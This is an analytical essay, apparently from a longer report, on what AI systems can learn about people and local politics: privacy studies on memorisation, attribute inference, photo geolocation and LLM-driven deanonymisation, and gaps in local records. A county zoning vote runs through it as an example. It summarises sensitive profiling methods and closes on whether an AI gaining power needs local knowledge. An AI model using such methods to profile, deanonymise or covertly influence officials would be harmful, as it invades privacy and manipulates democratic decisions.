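Even small models therefore store some private details. But someone looking for a clerk's phone number rarely has the text that came before it on an old web page, and anyone who has the page can read the number there. Pythia is also a poor guide to current models, which are far larger and may have learned from text with the contact details removed.

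The data centre company would care more about relationships than phone numbers. The closest test of what models know about relationships is *Remembering Unequally* (Kalhor and Mashhadi, 2025), which asked three models to list the coauthors of 1,596 researchers without searching. About half the researchers came from the most-cited quarter of their group and the rest from the least-cited quarter. On average, DeepSeek R1, the largest of the models, named 70% of a highly cited researcher's coauthors and 35% of a less cited researcher's.

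Both figures are too high. Kalhor and Mashhadi accepted two surnames as a match if they were more than 60% similar, so "Mills" would count as "Miller". They also excluded refusals, and lists with no support in the databases, from the averages. When they required 90% similarity, the shares fell to 33% and 10%, and the gap widened from a factor of two to a factor of three.

The three models did about equally badly on the less-cited researchers, which fits Li's finding that models recognise few scientists with few citations. This is only weak evidence about the effect of model size, since the models came from three different developers. Even these researchers had more than 100 citations each, and every citation can reprint the names of a paper's coauthors, so they are better documented than the people a commissioner consults before a vote, whose names are hardly ever printed.

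### What a name gives away

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested what GPT-4o associates with ordinary people by asking 303 residents of 19 EU countries to check its guesses about them. Each participant entered their full name into an online tool, chose three of 50 attributes and judged whether the guesses were right. The model's first guess was correct 45% of the time, and for 11 of the attributes it was correct at least 60% of the time.

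Most of the eleven attributes can be inferred from a person's name or from what is true of nearly everyone. For example, GPT-4o correctly gave the number of people the participant had killed for seven of the eight participants who asked, presumably by answering zero. Only three people tested awards received. The other nine attributes were sex or gender, sexual orientation, native language, other languages spoken, citizenship, eye colour, hair colour, facial hair and place of education.

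The table compares some of these with attributes that are harder to guess. The last column gives the share of participants who said the information was online.

| Attribute | People who tested it | Correct | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Place of residence | 24 | 29% | 58% |
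| Political ideology | 15 | 19% | 31% |
| Employer | 7 | 14% | 57% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |

Occupation is the most revealing row, because a name hardly narrows it down. Of the 30 people who tested it, 25 said their occupation was online, but GPT-4o got only two right. Eye colour was online for a third of the people who tested it, and GPT-4o was right 72% of the time. If the model's answers came mainly from training data about each person, it should have scored higher on occupation than on eye colour.

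Accuracy across all attributes was 61% when the information was online and 32% when it wasn't. Some of that difference probably reflects guessing rather than memory, because sex or gender is easy to guess, nearly always online and the attribute people chose most often. Names seem to matter at least as much as whether the information is online. Accuracy was 50% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% among those who thought it didn't.

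A simple correction would help to separate knowledge of a person from good odds:

gain = (a − b) / (1 − b)

Here *a* is the model's accuracy, and *b* is the accuracy of the best possible guess from the name alone. GPT-4o got 72% of eye colours right. If guessing from the name got 60% right, the gain would be 0.3, or 30% of the possible improvement, but if it got 70% right, the gain would be only about 0.07. For date of birth, *b* is practically zero, so the gain is about 0.04.

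Staufer and Morehouse don't estimate *b*, but they offer some evidence that GPT-4o wasn't purely guessing. It remained fairly accurate for less common values such as blue eyes, which it couldn't have done by answering "brown" for everyone. However, it could have done so by answering "blue" for people with Swedish names. The method may also have helped, because GPT-4o saw the first two letters of each true answer mixed in with random pairs of letters, and "bl" is a strong hint for an eye colour.

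GPT-4o sometimes did worse than a simple guess would have. It identified handedness correctly for only one of 17 people, although about nine in ten people are right-handed. Several models in a related test tended to answer "ambidextrous".

In that related test, which used 100 famous people, GPT-4o's precision on dates of birth was at least 83%, compared with two right answers out of 44 for the ordinary participants. The contrast is good evidence that the model had stored very little about most of the participants. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have probably stored more. The participants also gave only a name, and adding a job title or home town might have helped.

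The participants were mostly young men, and they chose what to test. Fewer than 3% picked their phone number or a medical condition, so the study provides little evidence about the most sensitive details.

### Clues in what people write

Someone who posts that the ferry was late again and that they still have thirty essays to mark is probably a teacher who lives on or near an island, even though the post mentions neither teaching nor an island. A model can infer this about a person who never appeared in its training data. In 2023, *Beyond Memorization*, by Staab, Vero and colleagues, showed that language models could infer location, occupation and income from people's writing with high accuracy, as *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* recounts. A later system by Du and colleagues reached 85–92% on such attributes, using posts that people wrote under pseudonyms.

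Language models mostly notice what a skilled human investigator would, but they cost less to use. Inference from writing works best for facts that people reveal without thinking. A teacher who mentions marking, for example, has no reason to hide the job. But elected officials have a strong reason to manage what the public can conclude about their alliances, and one may write warmly about a colleague because the two have fallen out. So a model's accuracy at inferring occupations doesn't show that it can infer loyalties.

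### Where someone took a photograph

Models can similarly infer where a photograph was taken. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and any picture that directly revealed its location. Gemini-3-Flash, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, placed 25.7% of them within 1 km of their true location and 58.5% within 25 km. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini were 17.0% and 48.4%. The cost was less than 20 cents a photo.

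Half of Gemini's guesses were within about 9 km of the true location, but the average error was 521 km because a few guesses were on the wrong side of a continent or further off. Plants, climate and terrain usually supported the rough location. The exact location depended more on small details such as signs, which were among the clues in 69% of the photos that Gemini placed within 1 km. When Shi and colleagues altered a few such details, the share of photos that Gemini placed within 1 km fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

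Accuracy differs by region, but the evidence on continents is hard to interpret. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the smallest errors in Europe and the largest in South America and Oceania. However, more than 67% of its landmark photos came from Europe, and many models' guesses clustered where the photos were densest. Researchers' photo sources are also uneven. *GeoContext* (2026) reports that Mapillary, a volunteer archive of street photos that supplied 63 of the 525 pictures, covers Western Europe and North America densely but has very little of mainland China.

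A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, tested ten models from April 2025 on 1,080 street views of South Korea. The models placed 37.4% of urban scenes within 20 km but only 13.6% of rural ones, and they often mistook smaller cities for Seoul. As with the questions about US counties, the models could barely tell some places apart even in a rich and well-documented country.

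A caption could matter more than the choice of model. When a caption named the place or somewhere nearby, the share of the best model's guesses that fell within 20 km rose from 42% to 98%. Vague captions about daily life made little consistent difference.

The data centre company already knows which county the commissioners live in, so locating a photo to within 25 km would add nothing. A guess within 1 km could reveal where somebody spends their time, and people post many photos. If each of ten photos had an independent 25.7% chance of being placed that precisely, the chance of at least one success would be about 95%, although the company wouldn't know which guesses were that accurate.

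### From an anonymous profile to a name

Linking goes further than inference because the aim is to identify a particular person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen and colleagues began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of what was left. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users and gave the wrong name for 25.

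They repeated the experiment with two groups from Reddit and with scientists from a set of partly redacted interviews that Anthropic published.

| Group | People | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 (27%) | 2 | 82% |

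Only the scientists were really anonymous, so the researchers had no known answers to check those nine matches against and judged them by hand. They had picked these 33 interviews from 125 because the scientists talked about their past research, which made them easier to find. The career-advice group did worst, probably because many of its members wrote about software jobs in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project.

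These people were easier to identify than the average user, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who posts a link to their own LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and has probably mentioned details that a careful person would leave out. They also had either a professional profile or a list of publications to be matched to, while a retired farmer on a county commission may have neither.

People who have posted more are much easier to identify. In another experiment, the researchers tried to match Reddit users' comments in a large film forum with the same users' comments in smaller ones. With the system set to 90% precision, it matched 3% of the people who had discussed one film in both places and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more. Finding a person seems to depend on how much they have written, much as recall of a fact depends on how many documents state it.

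For an official, the more relevant task is finding an unknown account from a known name. The researchers tested this too, using LinkedIn profiles and a pool of 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, the system found the right account for 55% of the people, while an older method based on lists of attributes found 0.1%. The share fell by about nine percentage points for every tenfold increase in the pool, so it would be about 45% for a million accounts if the trend stayed linear. But the test included only people with an account in the pool, and most county commissioners presumably don't post on Hacker News.

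Agents can also identify people from very little information. In the best-known older example of such identification, Netflix released a set of film ratings without names for a competition. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan, who now argues that AI's power will be limited, and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of ratings could be enough to identify a customer. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to this problem with AI agents in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. In the version with the fewest clues, the agents recovered 79.2% of the identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. In other tests, agents sometimes identified a person during an ordinary task without being asked to.

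A 2024 study by Nyffenegger and colleagues, as summarised by Lermen and colleagues, found that models often identified people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions. Most people in court cases are not famous, and court staff deliberately remove identifying details.

### When most people have no match

The 90% precision on Hacker News users depends on every one of them having an identity to find. Suppose somebody runs the same agent on 1,000 anonymous profiles, and only 100 have a findable match. Among those 100, the agent would name about 67 correctly and 7 wrongly. If it also named somebody for 7.4% of the other 900, the same rate of wrong guesses as before, that would add 67 wrong names. Only 67 of its 141 names, or 47%, would then be correct.

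The general formula is

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of people who have a match. Among people with a match, *T* is the share the agent names correctly and *M* the share it names wrongly. *F* is the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. With *T* at 0.67 and both *M* and *F* at 0.074, precision is 90% when everyone has a match, 82% when half do, 47% when a tenth do and 8% when one in a hundred does.

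The value of *F* is an assumption, because everyone in the Hacker News test had a match. It could be lower if searches for people without a match usually turn up no plausible candidates, or higher if the agent picks the closest candidate anyway.

A more cautious system avoids much of the problem by naming fewer people. Lermen and colleagues tested this by matching Reddit users' older comments with their newer ones, and included 5,000 people who had no match. They estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could find about 9% of those who did, and 90% of the matches it made would be correct.

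The test can't support that last claim. With so few matches, 90% precision requires *F* to be about one in a million, and a sample of 5,000 is too small to establish such a low rate. Even if the system had named nobody wrongly in that sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, which would make precision less than 2%. In the one-in-ten example, the same rate would give a precision of about 94%, ignoring mix-ups among people who do have a match. So caution probably does make the names trustworthy there, but the system would find 9 of the 100 people instead of 67.

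The right balance depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A company that wants to advertise can tolerate many wrong names, but one that approaches a commissioner about remarks somebody else wrote will probably lose that commissioner's vote.

### Unknown to the model but easy to find

GPT-4o gave the right occupation for 2 of 30 people, while an agent with search named 226 of 338. The first test went from names to facts and the second from facts to names, and they used different people. Even so, they show that a model can store almost nothing about a person who is still easy to find. A low recall score is therefore a bad measure of how much an AI could learn about people who post a lot.

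This applies even more to officials, whose names and positions are usually public. An agent can start from the commissioner's name and look for news reports, business records and old campaign pages. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* cites a study by Heiding and colleagues, which found that AI agents could build comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets from public information.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from search. *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes that no earlier study had systematically measured what web search adds to re-identification. Some Hacker News and Reddit posts were probably in the models' training data, so memory may have helped. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because more reasoning raised the share of matches in the film experiment from 5.2% to 8.5%. Shi and colleagues found that letting GPT-5-mini search the web raised the share of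 photographs it placed within 1 km from 7.6% to 11.1%, but didn't improve the share within 25 km. General knowledge of climate and buildings seems to be enough to find the rough location, and search helps narrow it down.

None of the four methods works well for a commissioner who has never posted anything and appears only in the minutes. A model can still guess the person's sex or native language from the name, but anyone at the commissioner's first meeting would notice those too.

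### Influence, loyalties and habits

None of these studies tested the facts the data centre company most wants, such as which commissioner the others follow, who owes whom a favour, whether the chair keeps promises, and whether anybody reads the engineer's report before the meeting. The closest results are poor or only loosely related. GPT-4o got political ideology right for 3 of 15 people and party membership for neither of the two people who tested it. Coauthor lists show relationships, but only published ones.

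The gap exists partly because researchers prefer questions whose answers they can check, such as a person's date of birth. Staufer and colleagues say this applies to their own 50 attributes, which are mostly discrete and easy to verify, and they note that judgements about a person can be ambiguous or contested. For example, two people who have worked with the same commissioner for years may disagree about who influences whom.

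A study could still measure this. Researchers could choose 200 county commissions at random and ask the members and senior staff, in confidence, who has the most influence over the others. An AI system would then try to name the same person using only the public record up to that date. The insiders' rate of agreement with one another would set a rough ceiling on the AI's score. The test would also need a simple baseline, such as always naming the chair. If the baseline were right for 50% of the commissions and the AI for 65%, the AI's gain would be 0.3 by the formula used for eye colour.

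The researchers could then ask the AI to predict the next year's votes, to test whether knowing the influential member helps. They should report unanimous commissions separately, because the AI can infer almost nothing from identical votes. If the AI did no better than the rule on those commissions but clearly better on the others, a lack of evidence would be what limited it. If it did no better on either, it would be failing to use evidence the county had already published.

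## Local information that search and browsing agents cannot reach

Most of the browsing tests described earlier covered facts already known to be online. Much of what happens in local politics is never posted online, and an agent can't open everything that is.

Nobody knows how much local information is out of agents' reach, even in the United States. MIT GOV/LAB's *Mapping local government transparency in the US* calls the overall picture "a mystery", because checking what each government publishes takes so much manual work that audits are rare. Most existing figures cover only one state or one kind of source.

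### Eight barriers

| What stands in the way | Example | What would open it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | Which commissioner the others follow | A resident or official willing to talk | Presence |
| It exists only on paper | The marriage registers in a parish archive | A visit or a records request | Presence or permission |
| It exists only as audio, video or scans | A recording of a council meeting | Transcription or text recognition | Software |
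| It is behind a form, login, fee or paywall | A land register | Filling in the form, or an account and a payment | Software for the form, permission for the rest |
| The site refuses AI crawlers | A local newspaper | A licence, or a change of settings | Permission |
| It is in a private group or messaging app | A neighbourhood WhatsApp group | A member willing to share it | Permission |
| Outside search engines index the platform poorly | A town's Facebook page | The platform's own search, or an agreement with its owner | Software or permission |
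| The language has little writing | A village assembly held in Wolof | A recording and an interpreter | Presence, then software |

Software can already transcribe speech and fill in public forms, and it will probably get better at both. But being more capable doesn't automatically get an AI permission to use information. A newspaper that refuses to let AI companies use its articles has at least as much reason to refuse a good model as a bad one. When information can only be collected in person, an AI needs a human to do it, though it could pay someone.

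Some records are hard to reach for several reasons at once. A parish register, for example, may be written by hand in old spelling and kept in a cupboard that only the priest can open. Even software that reads handwriting perfectly can't help until someone asks the priest for access and photographs the pages.

### What transcription opens

Software can transcribe large collections of council recordings cheaply. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) gathered recordings of more than 25,000 city council meetings from 115 Californian cities, over 75,000 hours in all, and transcribed them with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. One person listening full-time would need about 36 years to hear them. At an assumed price of 40 cents per hour of audio, transcribing them would cost about $30,000.

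Earlier researchers had collected meeting recordings from YouTube, but the Californian team found that this missed many towns, and many meetings in the towns it did cover. The team therefore searched city websites as well. An agent that searched only YouTube would miss the same recordings.

Once transcripts exist, anyone can search them. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a tool for searching about 200 hours of council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. A user who enters an issue gets ten relevant public comments, a summary that cites them, and the video of each speaker.

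Transcribing a year of one county commission's meetings would cost around $12 at the same assumed price. This assumes the commission meets twice a month for 76 minutes, which would produce about 30 hours of speech a year. The 76 minutes is the median meeting length in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which analyses recordings from several US cities.

To find out whom the commissioners follow, though, the data centre company needs an agent that knows who is speaking as well as what they said. The median meeting had 16 speakers. Software can separate the voices if the sound is good enough, but the researchers had to leave Oakland out of their analysis because its recordings were too short or corrupted.

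Many small places do not record their public meetings. A Cornell clinic that campaigns for remote access to public meetings reviewed 1,240 municipalities in New York State and found that only 285 (23%) still streamed or recorded their meetings, according to The Altamont Enterprise's *Local governments should be required to livestream meetings, says report*. Among towns and villages with fewer than 5,000 people, the share was 13%. AllOtsego, a local news site, lists three counties in the state where it was zero.

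Small towns can give good access to their council meetings. The ACLU of Rhode Island, a civil liberties group, checked whether the state's 39 city and town councils streamed their meetings, kept the recordings, linked to the documents and let people take part remotely. Only eleven did all four, but they included small towns as well as large ones. Whether an agent can follow a local government's meetings may therefore depend on whether one clerk set up a camera.

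### Paper, and asking for it

In Hamburg, a small city in Iowa, officials taped the council's agendas to the inside of a door downtown, according to the ITR Foundation, an Iowa policy group. The city's website was empty and its Facebook page had no posts after 2019, so an agent searching the web could not read the agendas that people could read in person.

Hamburg is an extreme case, but missing documents are common. A 2022 review of New York local governments, which AllOtsego also reports, found that 72% of towns failed to post meeting documents online and 25% failed to post minutes or recordings. A survey by CLOSUP, a policy centre at the University of Michigan, found that 90% of Michigan local governments used their websites to give information about public meetings. These results may differ less than they seem to, because a date and an address count as information about a meeting. An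 agent trying to work out who follows whom needs the votes and the planner's report.

A records request is the usual way to get a document that a government holds but hasn't published. An AI system could write a good request in seconds, but a member of staff still has to find the file, decide whether the law allows its release and black out whatever must stay private. *Locked out of local government* (Scicchitano and Kelety), an investigation by the Associated Press and CNHI News, reports complaints about high fees, delays and outright refusals. Researchers consulted for it said that local agencies generally have too few staff to handle requests efficiently. In a review of New York counties, 39% didn't acknowledge a request within the five business days that state law allows.

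Cheap AI could make those delays longer. If writing a request takes almost no time or money, companies, campaigners and curious residents will send more of them to the same few clerks, who can't answer any faster unless the county gives them better tools or hires more people.

Old paper records can matter for current politics because loyalties may go back decades. A marriage in a parish register might explain why two commissioners from different parties never vote against each other. Volunteers and archives have photographed many of these registers, and software can turn clear photographs into text. An agent would still have to match old spellings to living families, which is hard.

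### Forms, fees and logins

Some public information, such as land records, is hard to find through ordinary web search. Many US counties let anyone look up a deed by entering the owner's name or plot number in an online form. The result appears only after someone submits the form, so a search engine may never index it. An agent that can operate a browser could fill in the form if the site's terms allow automated use, and better software would make this more reliable.

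Somebody has to authorise the payment of a fee, and a login has to come from an account holder who is entitled to give the agent access. A company can arrange this without much difficulty for one deed, but it is harder for every deed in 3,000 counties, because each county may have its own website, prices and conditions.

Researchers can avoid much of that work by buying data that a company has already collected. The Californian researchers matched their automated transcripts with commercial collections of voter and property ownership records, but they still had to survey city clerks to learn when each city had let people attend meetings remotely.

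### Sites that refuse AI agents

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to state which automated visitors they accept. Visitors can ignore the file, but many sites also use security services that block automated visitors.

AI companies run training crawlers that collect text for future models, and other bots that build a search index or open a page when a user asks a question. A newspaper that blocks only training crawlers limits what future models will store about its town, but an agent could still read its articles. If the newspaper also blocks the bots that fetch pages on request, the agent can't use its articles at all.

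Restrictions on crawling spread quickly after AI companies announced their crawlers in 2023. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited 14,000 of the websites behind three public collections of training text in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). The share of text from sites that fully blocked at least one major AI developer or web archive rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the blocked share of text from news sites rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

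In recent counts, too, news sites blocked AI bots more often than other sites did. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites and could read the robots.txt files of 6,368. Depending on the bot, 14–18% of those sites blocked a training crawler, but fewer than 10% blocked a bot that searches or fetches pages for users. An analysis reported by Search Engine Journal found that, among 100 top news sites in the United States and Britain, 79% blocked at least one training bot and 71% blocked at least one live-retrieval bot.

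A county website or a small-town weekly is far less popular than these sites, and less popular sites are generally less likely to block crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 10.6% of the top million.

But a site's robots.txt is a poor guide to whether the site will serve an AI agent. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, compared the pages that sites sent to an ordinary browser with those they sent to a visitor that identified itself as an AI agent. In October 2026, 21% of the popular sites they could test refused a visitor that called itself ChatGPT's page-fetching bot. For bots of this kind, 88% of the refusals came from sites whose robots.txt didn't forbid the bot, and 62% of the sites that did forbid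 such a bot served it anyway.

Refusals were less common on sites ranked between 10,000th and one millionth, where 8–11% turned away page-fetching bots. Even these figures overstate the problem for the biggest AI companies, because sites could not verify the identity of the researchers' test visitors. Sites can verify Anthropic's real fetching bot because it connects from addresses that the company publishes. The researchers used it to request 180 pages that sites had refused to a test visitor using the bot's name, and it retrieved 77% of them. It skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or an opt-out, and the sites blocked only 2%.

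Crawler blocks probably keep verified agents from only a small part of what is on county websites. An agent built by a small company or a university may have more trouble. Often the county commission won't have made any decision about AI. Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that deliver and protect web pages, handled traffic for about half of the popular sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Cloudflare moved to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Someone at the county could let agents in by changing a setting, if they know it exists.

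News publishers are more likely to have refused bots on purpose. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, report that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites now disallow every bot that isn't on an approved list. The Journal's list includes more than 60 bots, three of them from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with the Journal's parent company.

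A weekly paper in a rural county has no prospect of a deal like that, and its archive may be worth less than the legal fees for negotiating one. Small automatic payments might suit it better. In Chen and colleagues' test, about 4% of the refusals that AI bots received were requests for payment.

Even when a site lets an agent in, it may not send the page a human reader would see. One major news publisher sent visitors that identified themselves as AI a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which ordinary browsers didn't receive. Chen and colleagues found very little of this, but a company with a stake in a zoning vote would have a reason to try it.

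### Private groups, thin languages and maps

Residents who oppose a data centre are likely to organise in a private Facebook group or a messaging app. Only members can read these groups, so outsiders cannot measure how much information they contain. Members write for their neighbours, not for the company building the data centre. If the company obtained a copy of the messages and the residents found out, the loss of support would probably outweigh the value of the information.

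Public posts can also be hard to find. Towns and local businesses post many announcements on social networks such as Facebook and, in China, WeChat, which outside search engines cover unevenly. The platform's own search usually works better, but the platform decides whether an agent may use it. In Hamburg, residents attended the council's meetings and streamed them through a Facebook group, so the best record of local government was on a platform the city didn't control.

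In languages with little writing, local information may never have been written down. Models had little trouble reading Wolof or Zulu in Lu and colleagues' test, so the main problem is finding text. If a village assembly speaks Wolof and keeps no minutes, an agent has no record to read. Someone could record the next assembly, but speech recognition tends to be worse in languages that developers have little speech to train on, so an interpreter may be the better choice for some time.

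Maps also have gaps. Mapillary, for example, has few street photographs from mainland China. Satellite and aerial pictures fill some of the gaps because they show roofs and roads even where nobody has written about them. They don't show which track floods in spring, who uses it, or which of two neighbours has the right to close it. A visitor could photograph the flooding, and a resident could explain any dispute over closing the track.

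### A zoning decision in one small county

Suppose the data centre company applies to build on farmland in a county of 8,000 people. In March, one of the five commissioners speaks against rezoning the land, and the commission postpones the decision. In May, the same commissioner votes in favour, and the rezoning passes by three votes to two. The company wants to know why the commissioner changed position, because it plans to ask for a second site next year.

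| Source | What it would show | Could a browsing agent lawfully get it? |
|---|---|---|
| State law and the county's zoning code | The rules, and who decides | Yes, if the county has published its code |
| The agenda and the planner's report | The proposal and the recommendation | Often, but some counties keep them only at the office |
| The minutes | How each commissioner voted | Often, after the commission approves them |
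| Video of the meetings | What the commissioner said and asked | Yes, with transcription, if the county made a recording |
| Deeds | Who owns the land around the site | Through a public search form, possibly for a fee |
| The weekly newspaper | Earlier disputes about the land | With a subscription or licence that covers AI use |
| Letters and emails to the commissioners | Who lobbied them | Only through a records request, with some parts removed |
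| The opponents' private group | Why some of them gave up | Only from a member |
| The access road | Whether lorries can use it | Only if somebody inspects it |
| A conversation over breakfast | Why the vote changed | Only from somebody who was there |

The agent learns the official story from the first four sources. The commissioner complained about the road in March, asked one question about it in May, and then voted yes. From this, the agent can reasonably guess that the road mattered.

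The deeds show that the field next to the site belongs to someone with the commissioner's surname. The agent might wrongly conclude that a relative stood to profit, since several unrelated families in a small county can share a name. A clerk would know at once whether the owner and the commissioner were related, while the agent would need birth or marriage records, some of them probably on paper.

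The emails are more useful. They show that the company's own engineer had offered to pay for a stronger road surface, but the agent could have learned that from the company. None of the documents records the breakfast at which a retired road foreman, whom the commissioner had trusted for twenty years, said the new surface would hold. The company should talk to the foreman if it wants support for its second site, but no document in the county mentions the foreman's influence.

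A resident might explain all this in two minutes, but might also repeat a rumour, since few people were at the breakfast. The company would be wise to ask more than one resident.

The agent could have read fewer documents before the vote, when the information could have helped the company most. In April it could have read the zoning code, the agenda, the planner's report and the deeds, and perhaps a transcript of the March meeting. The March minutes might still have been awaiting approval, and the response to a records request sent after that meeting could easily have arrived after the May vote.

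### Fewer newspapers, more transcripts

The weekly newspaper is the source most likely to disappear. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from Northwestern University's Medill Local News Initiative, reports that 170 US newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026. The number of counties with no locally based news source rose by 26 in a year to 238, about 8% of all counties. About 5,400 newspapers remain, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004.

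In southern Illinois, for example, a 130-mile stretch across five counties now has essentially no local journalism. The nearest regional paper has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. An investigative reporter who used to work at the paper said of the most distant counties that no one was "getting there routinely".

New outlets replace some of those that close. Medill's researchers found 75 start-ups in the past year, and *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) reports 287 since 2022. However, Fortune (2025) reported that the vast majority of new digital sites have been in cities and suburbs, while the shortage is worst in rural areas. In 2025, 1,524 counties had only one news source, according to the Medill Local News Initiative, so a single closure in any of them would leave it with none.

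Medill counts only professional outlets based in the county, so "no local news" slightly overstates the gap. A county on its list may still have a resident who streams meetings, or a newsletter from the next county that occasionally covers it. However, an agent may be unable to use a stream in a Facebook group.

Old articles are also becoming harder to reach. Nieman Lab's *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026) reports that 241 news websites were restricting the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, in January 2026, and 382 by May, 342 of them local. Part of that rise may come from a more thorough search, because the reporters added sites from another database. Publishers restrict the Archive partly because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking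 The Internet Archive* (2026) quotes a newsletter editor in a part of New York State with little local news, who relies heavily on archived articles from papers that have since closed. When such a paper's website goes offline, the archived copy may be the only one online.

Transcription and newspaper closures are hard to weigh against each other because they affect different information. Transcripts record what people said in an official meeting. A good local reporter also wrote down things that transcripts don't contain, such as who talked to whom in the corridor, which family had quarrelled with the planner, and why an item had disappeared from the agenda.

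These gaps also differ in whether anyone can fill them later. A recording from 2016 that nobody had time to watch becomes searchable once somebody transcribes it. If no reporter attends a meeting in 2027 and nobody records it, better software in 2030 can't recover what was said. Crawler blocks are easier to undo, because the articles still exist and the publisher can change its mind or sell a licence.

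For a county that records its meetings and posts its documents, the gains in what an agent can learn about official business probably outweigh the losses. No newspaper ever had the staff to report every word of every meeting, but an agent can now read all of them for a few dollars. If a county has neither recordings nor a newspaper, an agent may be able to learn less about its present than about its politics in 2005. In the New York figures, small places are the least likely to have recordings. Agents could therefore learn more about counties on average while the worst-documented ones fall further behind.

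Officials who know that software will search every public remark may also settle more matters before meetings, as far as open-meetings law allows. The transcripts would still be complete, but they would contain less that matters.

An AI with a budget could pay residents to attend local meetings and report what they heard. At $50 a meeting and 24 meetings a year, this would cost $1,200 a year for one county and about $286,000 for all 238 counties without local news. A large company could easily afford that, and the reports would replace some of the missing news coverage. But the residents would have to agree, they could misreport what they heard, and people in a small county would soon know who was taking notes and who was paying them.

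## Whether gaining power requires local knowledge in advance

The data centre company won its rezoning vote without hearing of the retired road foreman. It was lucky that its engineer had offered a road surface the foreman approved of. To depend less on luck next time, the company has to learn about people like him before the vote, but it can do so after arriving in the county. The two views disagree most about whether an AI can leave this learning until later.

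### When the answer can wait

An agent doesn't need to know a fact in advance if it knows what to ask, gets the answer in time, can check the answer and doesn't lose more by asking than it gains.

General knowledge is often enough to work out which local facts to look for. A model trained on text about small-town politics can look for the people outside the commission whom a county's commissioners listen to, even if it has no information about that county. But an agent with last year's clerk on file has little reason to check who the clerk is now, so an outdated fact can do more harm than a missing one.

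Answers can also come too late. In 1761, an army of the Marathas, a major Indian power, lost to the Afghan ruler Ahmad Shah Abdali at Panipat, north of Delhi. The historian C. A. Bayly notes in *Knowing the Country* (1993) that the head of the Maratha government received no letters from the army in the crucial days before the battle because Abdali's patrols and their allies had intercepted them all. An AI can send a question in a fraction of a second, but an opponent may still block the reply, and a county clerk may need days to find a file.

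Bayly also gives an example of checking a report from far away. In 1808, British officials in India examined a story about an intrigue involving Ranjit Singh, the ruler of Punjab. They doubted it partly because they were unsure the messenger could have travelled from Lahore to Benares in 35 days. An AI could similarly check thousands of claims against dates, distances and property records. It would have more trouble checking a claim that one commissioner secretly follows another, because two people who confirm it may have heard the same rumour.

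Besides taking time, asking questions can alert opponents. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of winning its second vote now and an 80% chance if it learns whom to talk to, but only a 30% chance if opponents discover that it has been asking around. Asking is still worthwhile as long as the chance of discovery is below 60%, since 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. If discovery would lose the vote outright, the limit is 37.5%. People may well object to a company asking who owes whom a favour, even though they wouldn't mind it asking for the date of a meeting.

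### Ten facts and one plan

If an AI has a 90% chance of getting each fact right, a plan that depends on ten independent facts, like the one described earlier, has about a 35% chance of succeeding (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per fact, the plan's chance rises to about 90%.

Few real plans are that fragile. The table shows how much the result depends on what the planner can do about mistakes. In every row except the second, the AI starts with a 90% chance of being right about each fact.

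| Arrangement | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All ten facts must be right | 35% |
| The same, with 99% accuracy per fact | 90% |
| Checks find and correct half of the mistakes | 60% |
| Checks find and correct nine mistakes in ten | 90% |
| The plan can survive one mistake | 74% |
| The plan can survive two mistakes | 93% |
| There is a second complete plan, based on ten other facts | 58% |
| Every step has its own backup, based on another fact | 90% |
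| The AI can try three unrelated plans of this kind | 72% |

Adding a backup for every step helps far more than adding a second complete plan, although both approaches use twenty facts. With backups, a step fails only if both of its facts are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A second plan helps less because a single wrong fact is enough to make either plan fail.

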